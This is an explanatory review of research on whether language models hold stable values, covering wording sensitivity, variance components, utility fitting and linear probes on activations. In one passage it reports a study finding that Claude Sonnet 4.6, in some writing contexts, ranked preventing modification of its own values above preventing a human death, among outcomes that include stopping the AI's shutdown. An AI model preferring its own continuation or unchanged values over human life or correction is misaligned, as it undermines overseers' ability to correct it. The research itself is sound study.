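# Internal representations as evidence of stable values beneath variable language model outputs

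## What is at issue, and the terms needed to follow it

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue a text, called the prompt, word by word. For some years researchers have asked such models survey questions about politics, morality and culture, and many have treated the answers as a sign of the values a model holds. But the answers often change when researchers reword a question without changing its content. Some researchers have therefore looked for a preference steadier than the answers in the numbers the model computes internally before it answers. Whether such a preference exists depends on why the answers vary.

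Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it agrees or disagrees with a proposal about traffic, and puts the proposal in four ways:

- "Cities should close their centres to private cars." The model agrees.
- "Cities should stop private motorists from driving into the centre." The model disagrees.
- "It is private cars that cities should keep out of their centres." The model agrees.
- "What cities should do is close their centres to private cars." The model agrees.

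These are wording variants, rephrasings meant to keep the content of a question the same. The example is invented, but similar real cases exist. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, about the claim that sex outside marriage is usually immoral. The model agreed when they asked for its "thoughts" on the claim and disagreed when they asked for its "view". The researchers had set the model to give its most probable answer every time, so chance does not explain the difference.

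### Three explanations of the same four answers

On the noise hypothesis, the model has one preference on the matter, and wording or sampling disturbs its expression. It favours closing city centres to cars, and the answer to the motorist wording was a slip. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, built this assumption into their mathematics. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 (receiving a pet parrot, say, or AIs gaining the legal right to own property). From the choices they fitted a utility to each outcome, which is a score such that differences between scores predict which option the model chooses. In their version the score fluctuates. At each choice the utility of an outcome is a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², which gives

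P(model chooses x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two means lie one unit apart and the variances add up to one, the model chooses the higher-scoring outcome about 84% of the time, and the other 16% of choices count as noise. Mazeika and colleagues found that such scores fitted the choices of larger models better, and concluded that value systems emerge with scale. A good fit does show that one score per outcome summarises the choices well. It cannot show what disturbs them, because the formula treats every departure as random before any data come in.

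On the absence hypothesis, the model has no preference about the policy, and the prompt produces each answer. A prompt about stopping motorists may resemble complaints in the training text, and one about closing centres may resemble planning documents. The model would then have continued each in the same style without evaluating the policy. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, describe this as the view that models are text generators "with no evaluative core". They doubt that a fitted utility function refutes it, since such fits are easy to obtain. Their own test strengthens whatever made an option attractive, because a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. They wrote 100 ladders, each with seven versions of an option from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. For GPT-5.4, only 41.3% of the resulting curves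 rose without a reversal when reasoning was off, and 58.6% did when it was on. A single small dip makes a curve fail, so these results weaken the earlier claim of coherence but do not establish that preferences are absent.

The format of the question also matters, because a forced choice produces an answer even if the model has no preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that high-level findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate once indifference was an allowed answer.

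On the context-relative hypothesis, the model has definite preferences, but they depend systematically on the context. On this hypothesis, the word "motorists" leads the model to take the driver's side, so that it really does disfavour closing the centre and would presumably disfavour higher parking charges too. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023), an early statement of the idea, reports that unrelated paragraphs, conversation topics and text formats all changed the values a model expressed. However, the changes were hard to predict, which fits poorly with the claim that the dependence is systematic. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) offer firmer evidence in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They gave five models the same paired choices, both with no stated task and while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.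 On questions such as which country has better "vibes", all five models shifted towards countries of the Global South in the video script and towards the Global North when there was no stated task. Trhlik and colleagues call the shifts "structured, not stochastic", since independent noise would not push five models the same way.

The literature does not always distinguish the three hypotheses. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asks whether a "resilient, latent value core" governs the answers or whether they are merely stochastic, which leaves out preferences that vary with context. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, assume that consistency is necessary for having a value. If that means consistency across every context, it rules out the context-relative hypothesis by definition.

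The answers "agree, disagree, agree, agree" are consistent with all three hypotheses. Under a simple noise model in which the underlying preference produces "agree" three times in four, this exact sequence has a probability of 0.75³ × 0.25, or about 10.5%. If the language model had no preference and was equally likely to give either answer, the probability would be 6.25%. The sequence is therefore only 1.7 times as likely under the noise model, which is very weak evidence for it. A context-relative account can make the sequence certain, but only because the researcher identified the responsible context after seeing which wording produced "disagree".

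Repeating the question helps only partly. If the model disagrees with the motorist wording 29 times out of 30, sampling is no longer a plausible cause, but the wording may still be distorting one underlying preference. It is even harder to distinguish the absence of a preference from a context-relative preference using the model's answers alone, because in both cases the prompt can determine the answer consistently. The difference is whether the model evaluates the policy somewhere between the prompt and the answer.

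### From a prompt to an answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, looks up a list of numbers for each token, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer and one token position. In a model of ordinary size, it is several thousand numbers long.

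Each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so that the numbers at "centre" come to reflect the "motorists" before it. A feed-forward step then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Neither step overwrites what was there. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, set it out, leaving aside some rescaling, the state x at layer l becomes

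x(l+1) = x(l) + attention output + feed-forward output

The residual stream is the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Because the layers only add to it, a researcher can separate it into its parts or add something to it.

Information flows only from left to right, so only the last position in the prompt can draw on the whole prompt. The model predicts the next token from the activation at that position, as Liu and Chu (2026) explain in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. It converts this activation into one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the software draws the next token from them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes these steps in full. The chosen token is then added to the text, and the process repeats.

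Chance affects the output only when a token is drawn from the model's probabilities. If, after some wording, "agree" is three times as probable as "disagree" and nothing else is likely, the model will disagree about one time in four. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the odds by raising them to the power of one over the temperature. At a temperature of 0.2, odds of 3 to 1 become 3⁵ to 1, or 243 to 1, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. A researcher can also skip the draw and read the probabilities directly. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, have models rate policy statements from 1 to 7. They draw 30 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.8 in one experiment, and use the probabilities of the seven digits in another. Sampling is thus the only source of variation that an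 experimenter can switch off, and wording still changes the activations and, through them, the probabilities.

### Directions, probes and readouts

An activation of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space along which researchers think the network encodes a property, such as favourability. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares the position along a direction to the setting of a slider, since a property can be present to varying degrees. Researchers look for directions because single neurons are often a poor guide. Networks represent more properties than they have neurons, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

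A probe is a small model, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a label from activations. A plain linear or logistic regression can do the job, as *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had two models choose between pairs of tasks, fitted a utility to each task, and trained a probe to predict that utility from the activation at the end of the task prompt. Their probe has the form

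readout = w · x + b

where x is the activation, w is the learned direction and b is a constant. The product w · x multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The number that comes out, for one item in one context, is the readout.

The direction can stay fixed while readouts change. In a two-dimensional example, let w be (2, −1) and b be zero. If the plain wording of the car question produces the activation (1.5, 1.0), the readout is 2.0. If the motorist wording produces (0.5, 1.2), the readout is −0.2. The direction is the same in both cases, but the activation's position along it differs. So finding a stable "preference direction" in a model does not mean that the model has stable preferences.

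A probe that predicts well shows that the activations contain information, but finding out whether the model uses that information in answering requires an intervention.

### Steering and activation patching

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. The researcher replaces x with x + c·w, where the size of c sets the strength of the change and its sign sets which way it goes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the best-known case. Researchers located a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that was strongly active only when a text or image concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. The feature evidently affected the model's output, but the model never reaches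 that level of activation unaided, so the effect is weaker evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use. For the car question, a researcher would add a multiple of the supposed favourability direction while the model processed the motorist wording, and check whether its answer changed from "disagree" to "agree".

Activation patching uses two prompts and needs no direction. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Here the researcher would run the plain wording, save the activation at some layer and position, and then run the motorist wording with the saved activation replacing the one at the same place. If the answer moves to "agree", the information that separates the two answers passed through that layer and position. Repeating the patch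 layer by layer, as *Negative Before Positive* (2026) does in its study of positive and negative valence, shows where the difference arises. Patching the final activation at the last position always transfers the answer, because the next-token probabilities depend only on that activation, so the informative results come from earlier in the network.

### Standing and occurrent preferences

Someone who prefers tea to coffee still prefers it while asleep. Philosophers call this a standing preference, one that a person has even when it is not active in thought or choice. An occurrent preference is active at the time, as when the same person chooses tea over coffee.

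The distinction matters because a network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one conversation to the next, whatever anyone types. Activations exist only while the model processes a text, and longer texts produce more of them. Probes, steering and patching as described here all work on activations, so they can directly detect only something like an occurrent preference, and only while the model is running.

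A model may still have standing preferences, just as the sleeper may. If it does, they lie in the weights, as a disposition to produce certain activations whenever a particular matter comes up. Evidence for such a disposition has to be a pattern over many separate runs, because a single favourable readout on the car question shows at most that the model evaluated the proposal favourably on that occasion. The context-relative hypothesis is also compatible with standing preferences if they are conditional, such as a lasting disposition to side with drivers in certain kinds of context.

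### What each hypothesis predicts inside the model

All three hypotheses are consistent with the four answers, but they predict different readouts. In the table, an item is one value question, however it is worded.

| Hypothesis | Readouts for one item | How answers relate to readouts | In the car example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | One value, roughly the same under every wording | Answers scatter around it | The readout for the motorist wording stays favourable although the model answers "disagree" |
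| Absence | No stable evaluation, only traces of the prompt's text | No readout forecasts answers to unseen wordings better than the item's content does | Readouts from the four wordings are no help with a fifth, beyond what the topic already tells |
| Context-relative | Values that move with the context | Answers follow the readouts | The readout drops for the motorist wording, and drops again for other questions put from the driver's side |

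The absence row includes a comparison with content because activations carry a lot of information about a text's topic. If a model tends to agree with environmental proposals, a probe could predict its answers by detecting that a question concerns the environment, without detecting any evaluation. Gilg and colleagues guard against this by training a second probe on a separate text-encoding model, which represents what the tasks say but has no part in the choice. Only what the first probe predicts beyond the second counts as a sign of preference.

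Real results will be less tidy than the table. Wording can disturb the model before the probed layer, for instance if the model misreads an awkward sentence. The readout then changes along with the answer even though the noise hypothesis is true. The change counts as evidence for context-relative preference only if a researcher who knows the context can predict its direction on items the probe has not seen. A null result is also ambiguous. A probe may fail because there is no preference, because it reads the wrong layer, or because the network encodes the preference in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

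The same hypothesis doesn't have to hold for everything a model says. Moore and colleagues found models more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones such as euthanasia. The same model could have a firm preference about one matter, none about another, and a preference about city traffic that depends on who seems to be asking, so researchers have to draw a separate conclusion about each one.

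## Measuring how much the answers vary

Anyone who looks inside a model for something steadier than its answers needs to know how much the answers vary and why. Early studies mostly compared answers between formats. Röttger and colleagues found in 2024 that results on a political test depended on how the prompt instructed the model to keep to a multiple-choice reply. In the same year, Moore and colleagues found fairly consistent answers between multiple-choice and open questions. Because the software draws each answer at random, these comparisons alone cannot separate changes caused by the prompt from changes that would have occurred anyway. Researchers can separate them by splitting the variance of the answers into components.

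### Three components of variance

An invented experiment has two policy statements, two wordings of each statement, and two answers to each wording. The answers are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Wording | Answers | Mean for the wording | Mean for the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close city centres to cars | Plain | 5, 7 | 6 | 5 |
| | Reworded | 4, 4 | 4 | |
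| Raise the tax on fuel | Plain | 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | Reworded | 2, 4 | 3 | |

The eight answers have a mean of 4 and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 2.0, which divides without remainder:

- Items: the two statement means each lie one point from 4, which gives 1.0.
- Wording: the two car wordings each lie one point from 5, which gives 1.0. The two fuel-tax wordings have the same mean, which gives 0. The average is 0.5.
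- Sampling: the variances within the four pairs of answers are 1, 0, 0 and 1, and their average is 0.5.

For an answer y to item i in wording w, the general formula is

Var(y) = Var_i( E[y | i] ) + E_i[ Var_w( E[y | i, w] ) ] + E_i,w[ Var(y | i, w) ]

where E stands for an average and the three terms are the item, wording and sampling components.

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, proposed this split as a test of whether a model understands what a user wants. They asked five models for numerical estimates about topics such as travel and personal finance, and produced different wordings of each prompt by translating it through a chain of languages and back into English. They define a model as understanding a request only if it responds the same way to every phrasing, so any effect of wording counts as "surface noise" by definition. This is reasonable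 for estimating a journey time, but for a question about values it assumes that the context-relative hypothesis is false.

Kunievsky and Evans point out that the sampling component combines the randomness of the draw with the model's uncertainty and the openness of the question. Setting the temperature to zero can move this variance into the wording component. Suppose a model agrees with probability 0.6 under one wording and 0.4 under another, and count agreement as 1 and disagreement as 0. At a temperature of one, the wording component is 0.01 and the sampling component is 0.24. At zero, the model always agrees under one wording and always disagrees under the other, so the wording component is 0.25 and the sampling component is 0. The total is the same, but a slight difference in probability now looks like complete dependence on wording. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*,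 quote a general warning to this effect from the statistician Evan Miller. They also report that a large model gave 80 different completions in 1,000 runs at temperature zero, so that setting doesn't guarantee repeatable answers.

### Six rewrites of 239 policy statements

Huang and colleagues applied the split to political opinions. Their 239 statements come from voting advice applications, which match voters with parties. One of them holds that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate at the door. Two of the six rewrite types reverse the meaning, one with an explicit "not" and the other with an opposite word such as "unable". The other four keep it:

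- the passive, in which organisers no longer come first;
- the it-cleft ("It is the vaccination certificate that organisers should be able to request");
- the wh-cleft ("What organisers should be able to request is a vaccination certificate");
- the support verb construction, which turns "request" into "make a request for".

A language model produced these four types of rewrite, and the researchers checked them by hand. Some statements did not allow every type, so there are 194 passives but only 122 support verb constructions. The prompt described the responding model as a voter, so the answers strictly concern models in that role.

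For each statement, let m₁ be the mean of the 30 ratings of the original and m₂ the mean of the 30 ratings of the rewrite. Huang and colleagues compute

wording component = average over statements of (m₁ − m₂)² / 2

item component = variance over statements of (m₁ + m₂) / 2

and take the average variance within a prompt as the sampling component. The table gives their results for two rewrites. The wording shares, which are wording divided by the sum of the three components, follow from their figures.

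| Model | Passive: items, wording, sampling | Wording share | It-cleft: items, wording, sampling | Wording share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.25, 0.62, 0.05 | 21% | 2.29, 0.76, 0.09 | 24% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.36, 0.19, 0.05 | 12% | 1.29, 0.42, 0.04 | 24% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.96, 0.23, 0.11 | 18% | 0.85, 0.40, 0.14 | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.53, 0.08, 0.05 | 12% | 0.49, 0.18, 0.05 | 25% |

When statements are reworded in the passive, wording accounts for about twelve times as much of the variance in Gemma-3-4B's ratings as sampling does. The rewording typically changes a rating by 1.1 points, while drawing a second answer to the same prompt changes it by 0.3, so random sampling cannot explain the wording effect. Each typical difference is the square root of twice the corresponding variance component. The content of the statement matters most, with a typical difference of 2.1 points between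 statements.

Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to wording. The larger models' ratings do change less with wording in absolute terms, but they also lie closer to the middle of the scale, which by itself makes every difference smaller. For it-clefts, wording accounts for the same share of the variance in both Gemma models.

A similar problem affects flips, which occur when a model takes opposite sides under two wordings that should get the same answer. Huang and colleagues count a flip only if the ratings for each wording lean clearly to one side. Combining two meaning-preserving rewrites in one sentence flipped 12.6% to 16.1% of such pairs for Gemma-3-4B, but at most 1.9% for Gemma-3-12B. However, Gemma-3-12B leaned clearly in only slightly more than half of all cases, and a move from clear agreement to neutrality does not count as a flip.

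The average also does not show how the effect is distributed across statements. A wording component of 0.62 could mean that all 194 statements move by about 1.1 points, or that 15 move by four points and the other 179 do not move. Widespread small shifts would look like general imprecision, whereas a few large ones would suggest that something specific happens on those statements. Researchers should therefore publish the differences for individual statements alongside the component.

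Some of the variance may come from changes in meaning rather than wording. "It is the vaccination certificate that organisers should be able to request" suggests that they should be able to request the certificate and nothing else, so someone with a settled view might rate it lower than the original. In all four models the it-cleft has a larger wording component than the passive, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in meaning may have survived their checks.

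### Reliability, and what averaging does to it

Reliability is the share of the variance in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the items, as opposed to the particular wording or draw. If a researcher averages the answers over w wordings, with r samples of each, then

reliability = items / ( items + wording/w + sampling/(w·r) )

Auditors use formulas like this to decide what to collect more of. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), for example, applies one to the brands that language models recommend. The figures below illustrate the approach with the Gemma-3-4B components for passives. The last row assumes that further wordings would have effects as large as the passive's and independent of each other, because Huang and colleagues did not test ten wordings of the same kind.

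| Design | Reliability with items = 2.25 | Reliability with items = 1.94 |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, one answer | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| One wording, 30 answers | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Ten wordings, one answer each | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The published item component is the variance of statement averages, each taken over two wordings, so it still includes half the wording variance. The right-hand column subtracts that half, 0.31, from the published 2.25, leaving 1.94. This subtracts slightly too much if the passive shifts all statements in the same direction, because a common shift adds to the wording component without making the statement averages vary more.

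Thirty answers to one prompt provide little more information about a model's average position than one answer does, because they all share the effect of the prompt's wording. Didenko and colleagues cite a study in which going from one repeat to 20 raised a similar coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that, for models that grade text, resampling a fixed prompt measures a property of the sampler and should not be treated as a measure of reliability. It is a related mistake to treat repeats as independent observations, since two answers to the same prompt correlate at about 0.98 in the Gemma example.

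Reliability also depends on the choice of items. If the statements were more alike, with an item component of 0.5, the same wording and sampling components would give one answer a reliability of 0.43. The model would be no less steady, but its answers would differ less from one statement to another. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* therefore recommends publishing the phrasing component next to the reliability ratio.

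A reliability of 0.97 may look like the discovery of a stable preference behind variable answers. But the formula contains only variances, and the result is the same whether the wording effect is an error or not. Imagine three models that give identical ratings of the car proposal, 6 under the plain wording and 4 under the motorist wording:

- One evaluates the proposal at 5 in both cases, and the wording pushes the reported number up or down.
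- One evaluates the proposal at 6 when the text presents it as town planning, and at 4 when the text presents it from the driver's side.
- One evaluates nothing. Some words in the prompt make high digits more probable and others make low digits more probable.

Averaging over ten wordings gives all three models the same highly repeatable score. For the model with one evaluation, the score estimates its preference. For the model with two, the score blends different preferences. Similarly, if a person wants coffee in the morning and wine in the evening, their average preference over the day may be very repeatable without describing what they want at either time. For the model that evaluates nothing, the score reflects words that the ten wordings share. High reliability therefore shows that the items differ in some way that survives rewording, but it doesn't show whether the model prefers some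 items to others.

### Changing the task around the question

Trhlik and colleagues varied the setting of a question, which rewording does not change. They added a line before each choice telling the model what it was writing, and a line after the options telling it to decide as part of that task. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before it chose. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four traits were subjective, such as having cooler people, and the other two, democracy and life expectancy, were objective.

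For every model, trait and pair of contexts, Trhlik and colleagues tested whether the model favoured different countries in the two contexts. They used only choices that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the options. Of the 300 comparisons, 111 (37%) were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about 15.

They then set the effect of context against that of paraphrase and temperature, on Llama-3.3-70B only:

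| What changed | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|
| Context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Sampling temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

The temperature result is what chance would produce. The paraphrase result is close to chance too, since 30 independent tests would produce three or more significant results by luck about 19% of the time. The paraphrase result seems to conflict with the large wording effects that Huang and colleagues found, but the two experiments differ. Here the options were country names, which leave little to reword, the model was many times larger, and the measure was a count of significant results rather than a variance. Context mattered more than paraphrase for these choices on this model, but that is not enough to generalise to policy statements.

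Context produced significant shifts in 40% of comparisons on subjective traits and in 31% on objective ones. Life expectancy in Peru, for example, does not depend on whether the model is writing a school essay, so a preference cannot explain the shifts on that trait. Whatever causes those shifts may also cause some of the shifts on subjective traits. Trhlik and colleagues say their data do not show whether the model's preferences changed or whether it inferred something different about what the user expects.

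In their second experiment, they fitted utilities to choices among 50 outcomes, such as receiving money, preventing a death or stopping a shutdown of the AI. The outcomes kept broadly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of them changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of the AI's own values above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other contexts.

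Exchange rates, the ratios between the utilities of two outcomes when "no change" is set to zero, also varied. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate in the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Estimation error alone would produce some gap, because this figure compares the largest and smallest of five imprecise estimates. Between two contexts, the rate typically shifted by a factor of 1.55. Trhlik and colleagues report shifts of twentyfold or more for a tenth of the pairs. Some of these probably occur because ratios become unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero.

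### How a utility model turns context into noise

Mazeika and colleagues fitted a formula that has a mean and a variance for each outcome but no term for wording or context. Suppose a model chooses x over y 84% of the time. It might have an 84% chance of choosing x under every prompt, or it might always choose x under 84% of the prompts and always choose y under the rest. If the researcher pools the choices before fitting, both cases produce the same means and variances, even though the prompt fully determines the choice in the second case.

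Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times, put the options in both orders, and pooled the results. On five pairs where the models had no firm preference, GPT-4o often chose whichever option was labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. A model that always picks A is completely predictable, but because the options are swapped, it chooses each outcome half the time and is scored as indifferent. That is arguably the right result, since a habit about labels has nothing to do with the outcomes. But pooling is misleading when the variation does concern the outcomes. A model that always prefers x when writing news and always prefers y when writing for Reddit would also be scored as indifferent.

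Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they fitted to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hold when the form of the questions changes. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered spelling and punctuation, rephrased the question, changed the option labels, and placed long software-engineering logs before it. The fitted means remained highly correlated throughout, which is good evidence that the utilities are not an accident of one prompt. But when outcomes range from small sums of money to saving a child's life, the extremes dominate a correlation, and the correlation of 0.96 that Trhlik and colleagues found shows how much reordering a high correlation can hide. Researchers who train probes on fitted utilities face the same problem, because the fit averages out any dependence on context before the utilities are used as labels.

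### Changing the form of the answer

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, asked whether ratings, choices and free text reveal the same values. They presented 5,144 situations from four existing collections to 35 configurations of open-weight models. For each situation, the model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs, and wrote its own answer without seeing any options. In one case, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, chose a different response in all eight paired comparisons, and wrote about legal options and safety in its own answer.

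Ratings and choices agreed moderately well. In the 17 configurations with usable data, the median model chose the option it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. In ten of them, the effect met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. To compare the free text with the other formats, Chetvergov and colleagues had other models score each answer for ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, and then compared the order of the ten values between formats. The median rank correlations were 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free text, and 0.43 between ratings and free text. A separate 40-item questionnaire was almost unrelated to the free text, with a median correlation of 0.04 in 14 configurations.

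It would be too strong to conclude that the formats disagree. The main scorer found no value at all in almost half of the free answers, and no configuration had enough scorable text to meet the researchers' own requirement. Chetvergov and colleagues describe the comparison of value profiles as limited by coverage, and say it is not evidence of a zero effect. Unreliable scoring also lowers correlations in a predictable way:

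observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If ratings and free text each had a hypothetical reliability of 0.6, an observed correlation of 0.43 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.72, and the disagreement between them could be mostly measurement error. No plausible correction would make a correlation of 0.04 strong, although each of those correlations is based on only ten values.

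All 17 configurations that met the criteria for this test preferred their own earlier free answer to the responses supplied by the researchers, usually by a wide margin. This is some evidence that a value persists from one format to the next, but it could also reflect a preference for text in the model's own style.

Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios in which both options were legitimate, and varied the role, topic, language and temperature. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed much the same. A stable ranking is useful for comparing models, but it has little bearing on whether one model has a steady position, because a change of role that moved every model's score by the same amount would leave the ranking intact.

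### The same dispute about people

Political scientists have argued about unstable survey answers since the 1960s. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse examined interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Answers to policy questions correlated weakly from one interview to the next. Answers on whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business correlated about as weakly over four years as over two, whereas gradual changes of opinion would be expected to weaken the correlation over time. Converse proposed that a minority held fixed opinions and that everyone else answered as if at random. He later called such random answers non-attitudes.

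Christopher Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued that people have stable attitudes and that their answers vary because vague questions measure those attitudes badly. Once he corrected for measurement error, the estimated attitudes were highly stable. He also found that the size of the error had little to do with how educated or politically interested people were, which is hard to explain if a large uninformed group was guessing.

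In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1992) rejected an assumption behind Achen's correction, that each person has one true attitude on an issue. They argued that most people hold conflicting considerations. A question brings some of these to mind, and the person answers by averaging over them. Wording and earlier questions change the answer because they change which considerations come to mind.

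Converse's account corresponds to the absence hypothesis and Achen's to the noise hypothesis. Zaller and Feldman's account comes close to the context-relative hypothesis if context systematically determines which considerations come to mind. If chance largely determines this, their account predicts that someone with real and lasting considerations will still give scattered answers. For a language model, this would mean that the weights contain stable considerations but no stable overall preference.

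The dispute lasted partly because weak correlations fit more than one account. If 40% of people have fixed opinions, split evenly for and against, and the other 60% toss a coin at each interview, the correlation between any two interviews is 0.40. If instead everyone has a fixed attitude and each answer measures it with a reliability of 0.40, the correlation is also 0.40, however far apart the interviews are. To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher needs many answers from each person to see whether some people never change their answers while others change them constantly.

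Interviewers could rarely get so many answers from one person, but experimenters can get them from a language model. Every new conversation starts from the same weights, so a researcher can present one statement in 50 wordings without the fatigue or changes of opinion that might affect a person's answers. If the answers to some statements stay the same across wordings and the answers to the rest vary at random, that supports Converse's account for the second group. Even then, the researcher would have to look for a feature of the wordings that predicts the answers and find none.

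Economists face a related difficulty when they test whether preferences are stable. Such a test always relies on some assumption about the noise, so a failed test may mean that this assumption was wrong. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares two ways of measuring people's attitudes to risk, asking them to choose between options and asking them to value each one. Some of its more detailed tests count against stable preferences "and/or our ancillary assumptions".

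### Why more answers do not settle it

The difficulty can be put in one line. Write the model's answer to item i in wording w as

answer = a(i) + d(i, w) + e

where a(i) is the average over wordings, d(i, w) is the departure under one wording, and e is the sampling error. With enough samples e averages out, and with enough wordings a researcher can estimate the other two terms as precisely as desired. On the noise hypothesis, a(i) is the preference and d(i, w) is a distortion. On the context-relative hypothesis, the preference is the sum a(i) + d(i, w), at least where the departures follow the context. On the absence hypothesis, neither term is a preference. All three agree about every number in the table of answers.

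Answers can still eliminate simple versions of each hypothesis. The small sampling component in Huang and colleagues' data rules out random sampling as the cause of most of the variation. The large item component rules out a model that picks ratings without regard to the statement, but not one that responds to the statement's topic without evaluating it. The context shifts that Trhlik and colleagues found share a direction, but a defender of the noise hypothesis can reply that a distortion may be systematic, as when a bathroom scale reads two kilos heavy on carpet. More answers of the same kind will not refute that reply.

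The three hypotheses do disagree about readouts, and to obtain those a researcher first has to train a probe.

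## Training a probe and checking what it reads

Training a probe for preferences requires a preference score and an activation for each item. Gilg and colleagues describe the procedure in most detail, for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. Their probes predict very well which tasks a model prefers. But a probe can predict preferences without detecting them, and its readouts can stay steady when the wording changes for reasons unrelated to values.

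### From choices to a direction

Gilg and colleagues collected 6,000 tasks from five public sources: real requests to ChatGPT, general instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and requests that bring two values into conflict. The model chose which of two tasks to complete, with the two in random order. Gilg and colleagues then fitted utilities to the choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, describes about 15 comparisons per task, mostly between tasks with similar utilities.

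They then ran the model on each task alone, with no alternative to choose from, and saved the residual-stream activation at one layer and one position. For Gemma, they used the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message and so comes after the whole task. For Qwen, they used the last token before the reply. They chose the layer by comparing results on held-out tasks, which led them to layer 32 of 62 for Gemma.

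The last step is ridge regression, which finds the weights w and the constant b of the readout w · x + b that minimise

Σ (u − w · x − b)² + α‖w‖²

where u is a task's utility, x is its activation, and the sum runs over the training tasks. The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on large weights, and α sets its size. The penalty is necessary because an activation in Gemma has 5,376 numbers and there were only 4,000 training tasks. With more weights than tasks, an unpenalised regression could reproduce almost any 4,000 labels exactly, including random ones. Gilg and colleagues used another 1,000 tasks to choose α. The exact value made little difference, since the correlation with the utilities stayed between 0.862 and 0.870 at three values of α from 1,000 to about 21,500.

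They tested the probe on new tasks, whose utilities came from a separate round of choices. For a harder test, they sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13, and predicted the utilities in the remaining one. They repeated this with each topic left out in turn and pooled the predictions. The squared correlations, in brackets, are the share of the variance in utilities that the readouts account for.

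| Model | New tasks, familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 (75%) | 0.834 (70%) |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 (89%) | 0.872 (76%) |

All four correlations are high. Leaving out the topic makes little difference for Gemma, but it raises the unexplained share of the variance for Qwen from 11% to 24%, so some of what the Qwen probe learned applied only to particular topics.

### Content that paraphrases share

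Every wording of the car question mentions cars and city centres, so a probe that detected only these topics would give nearly the same readout for every wording. The noise hypothesis also predicts a steady readout. Topic can also predict preferences well. Gemma, for example, strongly prefers mathematics and fiction, and avoids harmful requests. If differences between topics made up 60% of the variance in utilities (an invented figure), a probe that recognised only the topic would reach a correlation of √0.60, or about 0.77.

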